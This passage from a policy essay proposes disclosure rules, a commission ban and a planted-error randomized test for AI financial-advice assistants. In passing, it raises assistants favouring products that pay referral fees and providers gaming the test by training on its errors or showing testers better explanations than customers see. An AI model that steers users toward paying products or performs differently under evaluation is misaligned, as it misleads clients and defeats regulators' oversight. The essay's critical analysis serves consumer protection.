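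The case for making assistants **disclose commercial interests** is getting stronger as their business models change. Mills expects subscription tiers, referral fees and paid placement to develop outside the regulated sector. But a general notice of the bank's interest barely protected investors in the two-fund experiment, and "Sponsored" labels left most of a chatbot's influence intact. A useful disclosure would at least name the product that earns a payment and state the amount, next to the recommendation. Journalists and regulators could also use it to check whether the assistant favours whoever pays, which is a good reason to require it even if clients ignore it.

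Removing a conflict of interest is likely to protect clients better than disclosing it. Since the end of 2012, the UK has banned advisers from taking commission from product providers for new retail investment advice. If general AI assistants start to earn referral fees from funds, extending that ban to them would spare clients from having to work out how much to discount the advice.

All three of these rules specify what a provider must display. The remaining option is to require providers to show through testing that their explanations help people reject planted errors without rejecting more good advice. Providers could then use any format that works.

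### What the test would look like

Researchers would randomly assign people to receive the same recommendations with or without the explanation. Each person would enter their own circumstances and make ten decisions with experimental money, ideally over several weeks. Nine recommendations would be sound, and one, at a random point, would contain a planted error: a wrong fact about the person, a dominated fund, a portfolio that contradicts the person's stated plans, or advice given without asking about something essential. The assistant would explain the bad recommendation the same way it explains the good ones.

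The researchers would report how often each group followed sound advice and how often it rejected unsound advice. To pass, an explanation must raise the second rate by a stated minimum and must not lower the first by more than a stated margin. These two numbers should depend on the stakes. Let $u$ be the rise in the rejection of unsound advice and $s$ the fall in the following of sound advice. With $p$, $G$ and $L$ again standing for the share of sound advice, the gain from following it and the loss from following unsound advice, the explanation helps when

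$$(1-p)\,u\,L > p\,s\,G.$$

If 90% of the advice is sound, a typical gain from following sound advice is £100 and a typical loss from following unsound advice is £300, an explanation benefits customers overall only when $u > 3s$, where $u$ is the rise in rejection of unsound advice and $s$ is the fall in acceptance of sound advice. A test that tolerates a fall of 2 percentage points in acceptance of sound advice should therefore require a rise of more than 6 points in rejection of unsound advice.

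Chance could produce a rise of 6 points in a small experiment, so the whole 95% confidence interval should lie above 6, and the interval for the fall should lie entirely below 2. Suppose that people reject 40% of the unsound advice without the explanation and 50% with it, and follow 80% of the sound advice either way. Some people accept nearly everything, so nine decisions by one person tell us less than nine people's decisions would. If one person's decisions have a correlation of 0.2, her nine count as about 3.5 independent ones. With 3,000 people in each group, the standard errors are

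$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4\times0.6+0.5\times0.5}{3000}}\approx 1.3 \text{ points}$$

for unsound advice and

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\times0.8\times0.2}{3000\times3.5}}\approx 0.6 \text{ points}$$

for sound advice. An explanation this good would pass both parts about 83% of the time. The total of 6,000 participants is large, but the FCA's credit study had more.

The report should also give results for each kind of error, because an average could hide opposite effects like those the factor table had in the credit study. With four kinds of error, each would have about 750 people per group and a margin of about 5 points either way, which is small enough to detect a serious reversal.

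No explanation in the financial experiments has met this standard. The sources in the Theta experiment come closest, but that experiment was much smaller and used general knowledge questions. Banning every explanation that fails would be premature. A sensible first step would be to make large providers publish both rates. Regulators could then set a pass mark once they know what good explanations can achieve.

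### Objections to the test

The test would fail some explanations that leave clients better off. Suppose an explanation makes clients 10 percentage points more likely to follow sound advice and 5 points more likely to follow unsound advice. With the same stakes, a thousand recommendations would bring clients an extra £9,000 in gains and £1,500 in losses. Anyone who thinks underreliance is the main problem will want to keep that explanation, and a regulator could see the case for it if the rates for both sound and unsound advice were published. But the benefit lasts only while the advice stays good. A provider that uses this benefit to justify its explanation should have to prove separately that its advice is good, and should not claim that the explanation protects people from mistakes.

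Small firms can fairly object to the cost of testing. If each participant costs £10, a test with 6,000 participants costs £60,000, excluding design and analysis. Mills counted more than 20 new frontier models between late 2025 and mid-2026, and testing them all would cost more than £1.2 million. A company with hundreds of millions of users can afford that, but a new robo-advisor can't. A regulator or trade body could test a few standard formats for small firms to adopt. Larger providers could run a full test each year and smaller checks after major updates, which would catch most important changes.

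Providers will also design their explanations to pass the test. That is partly the aim. If a provider starts displaying the client's investment horizon because testers plant false ones, real clients will benefit too. Attaching warnings to every recommendation would not work, because people would then reject sound advice as well. The greater danger is that a provider trains its assistant on the particular errors used in the test, or shows testers a better explanation than its customers see, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars ran cleaner in emissions tests than on the road. An independent body should choose the errors, keep them secret and change them for each test. It should also compare the tested explanations with a sample from real conversations.

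The most difficult objection is that **planted errors are unrealistic**. Researchers can make them more typical by copying mistakes from complaints, audits and the assistant's own logs. They can also make them rarer, for example by showing each person one error in forty recommendations, which takes more of each person's time but doesn't require more people. But participants know they are in a study and have less to lose than someone investing her pension, and researchers can't plant kinds of error that nobody has thought of yet. A pass would show that an explanation helps with known kinds of mistake under favourable conditions. A pass could never replace checks on the advice itself, because half of the unsound advice in the example still gets through.

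The FCA could introduce such a test for regulated firms without new legislation, through guidance saying that firms testing explanations of advice under the Consumer Duty should measure both rates. Extending the test to general assistants would take a further step. Mills points to the Designated Activities Regime, which lets the Treasury bring a specific activity under FCA rules without requiring every company that does it to become an authorised firm. Recommending named investment products to individuals could be one such activity, whatever software makes the recommendation.
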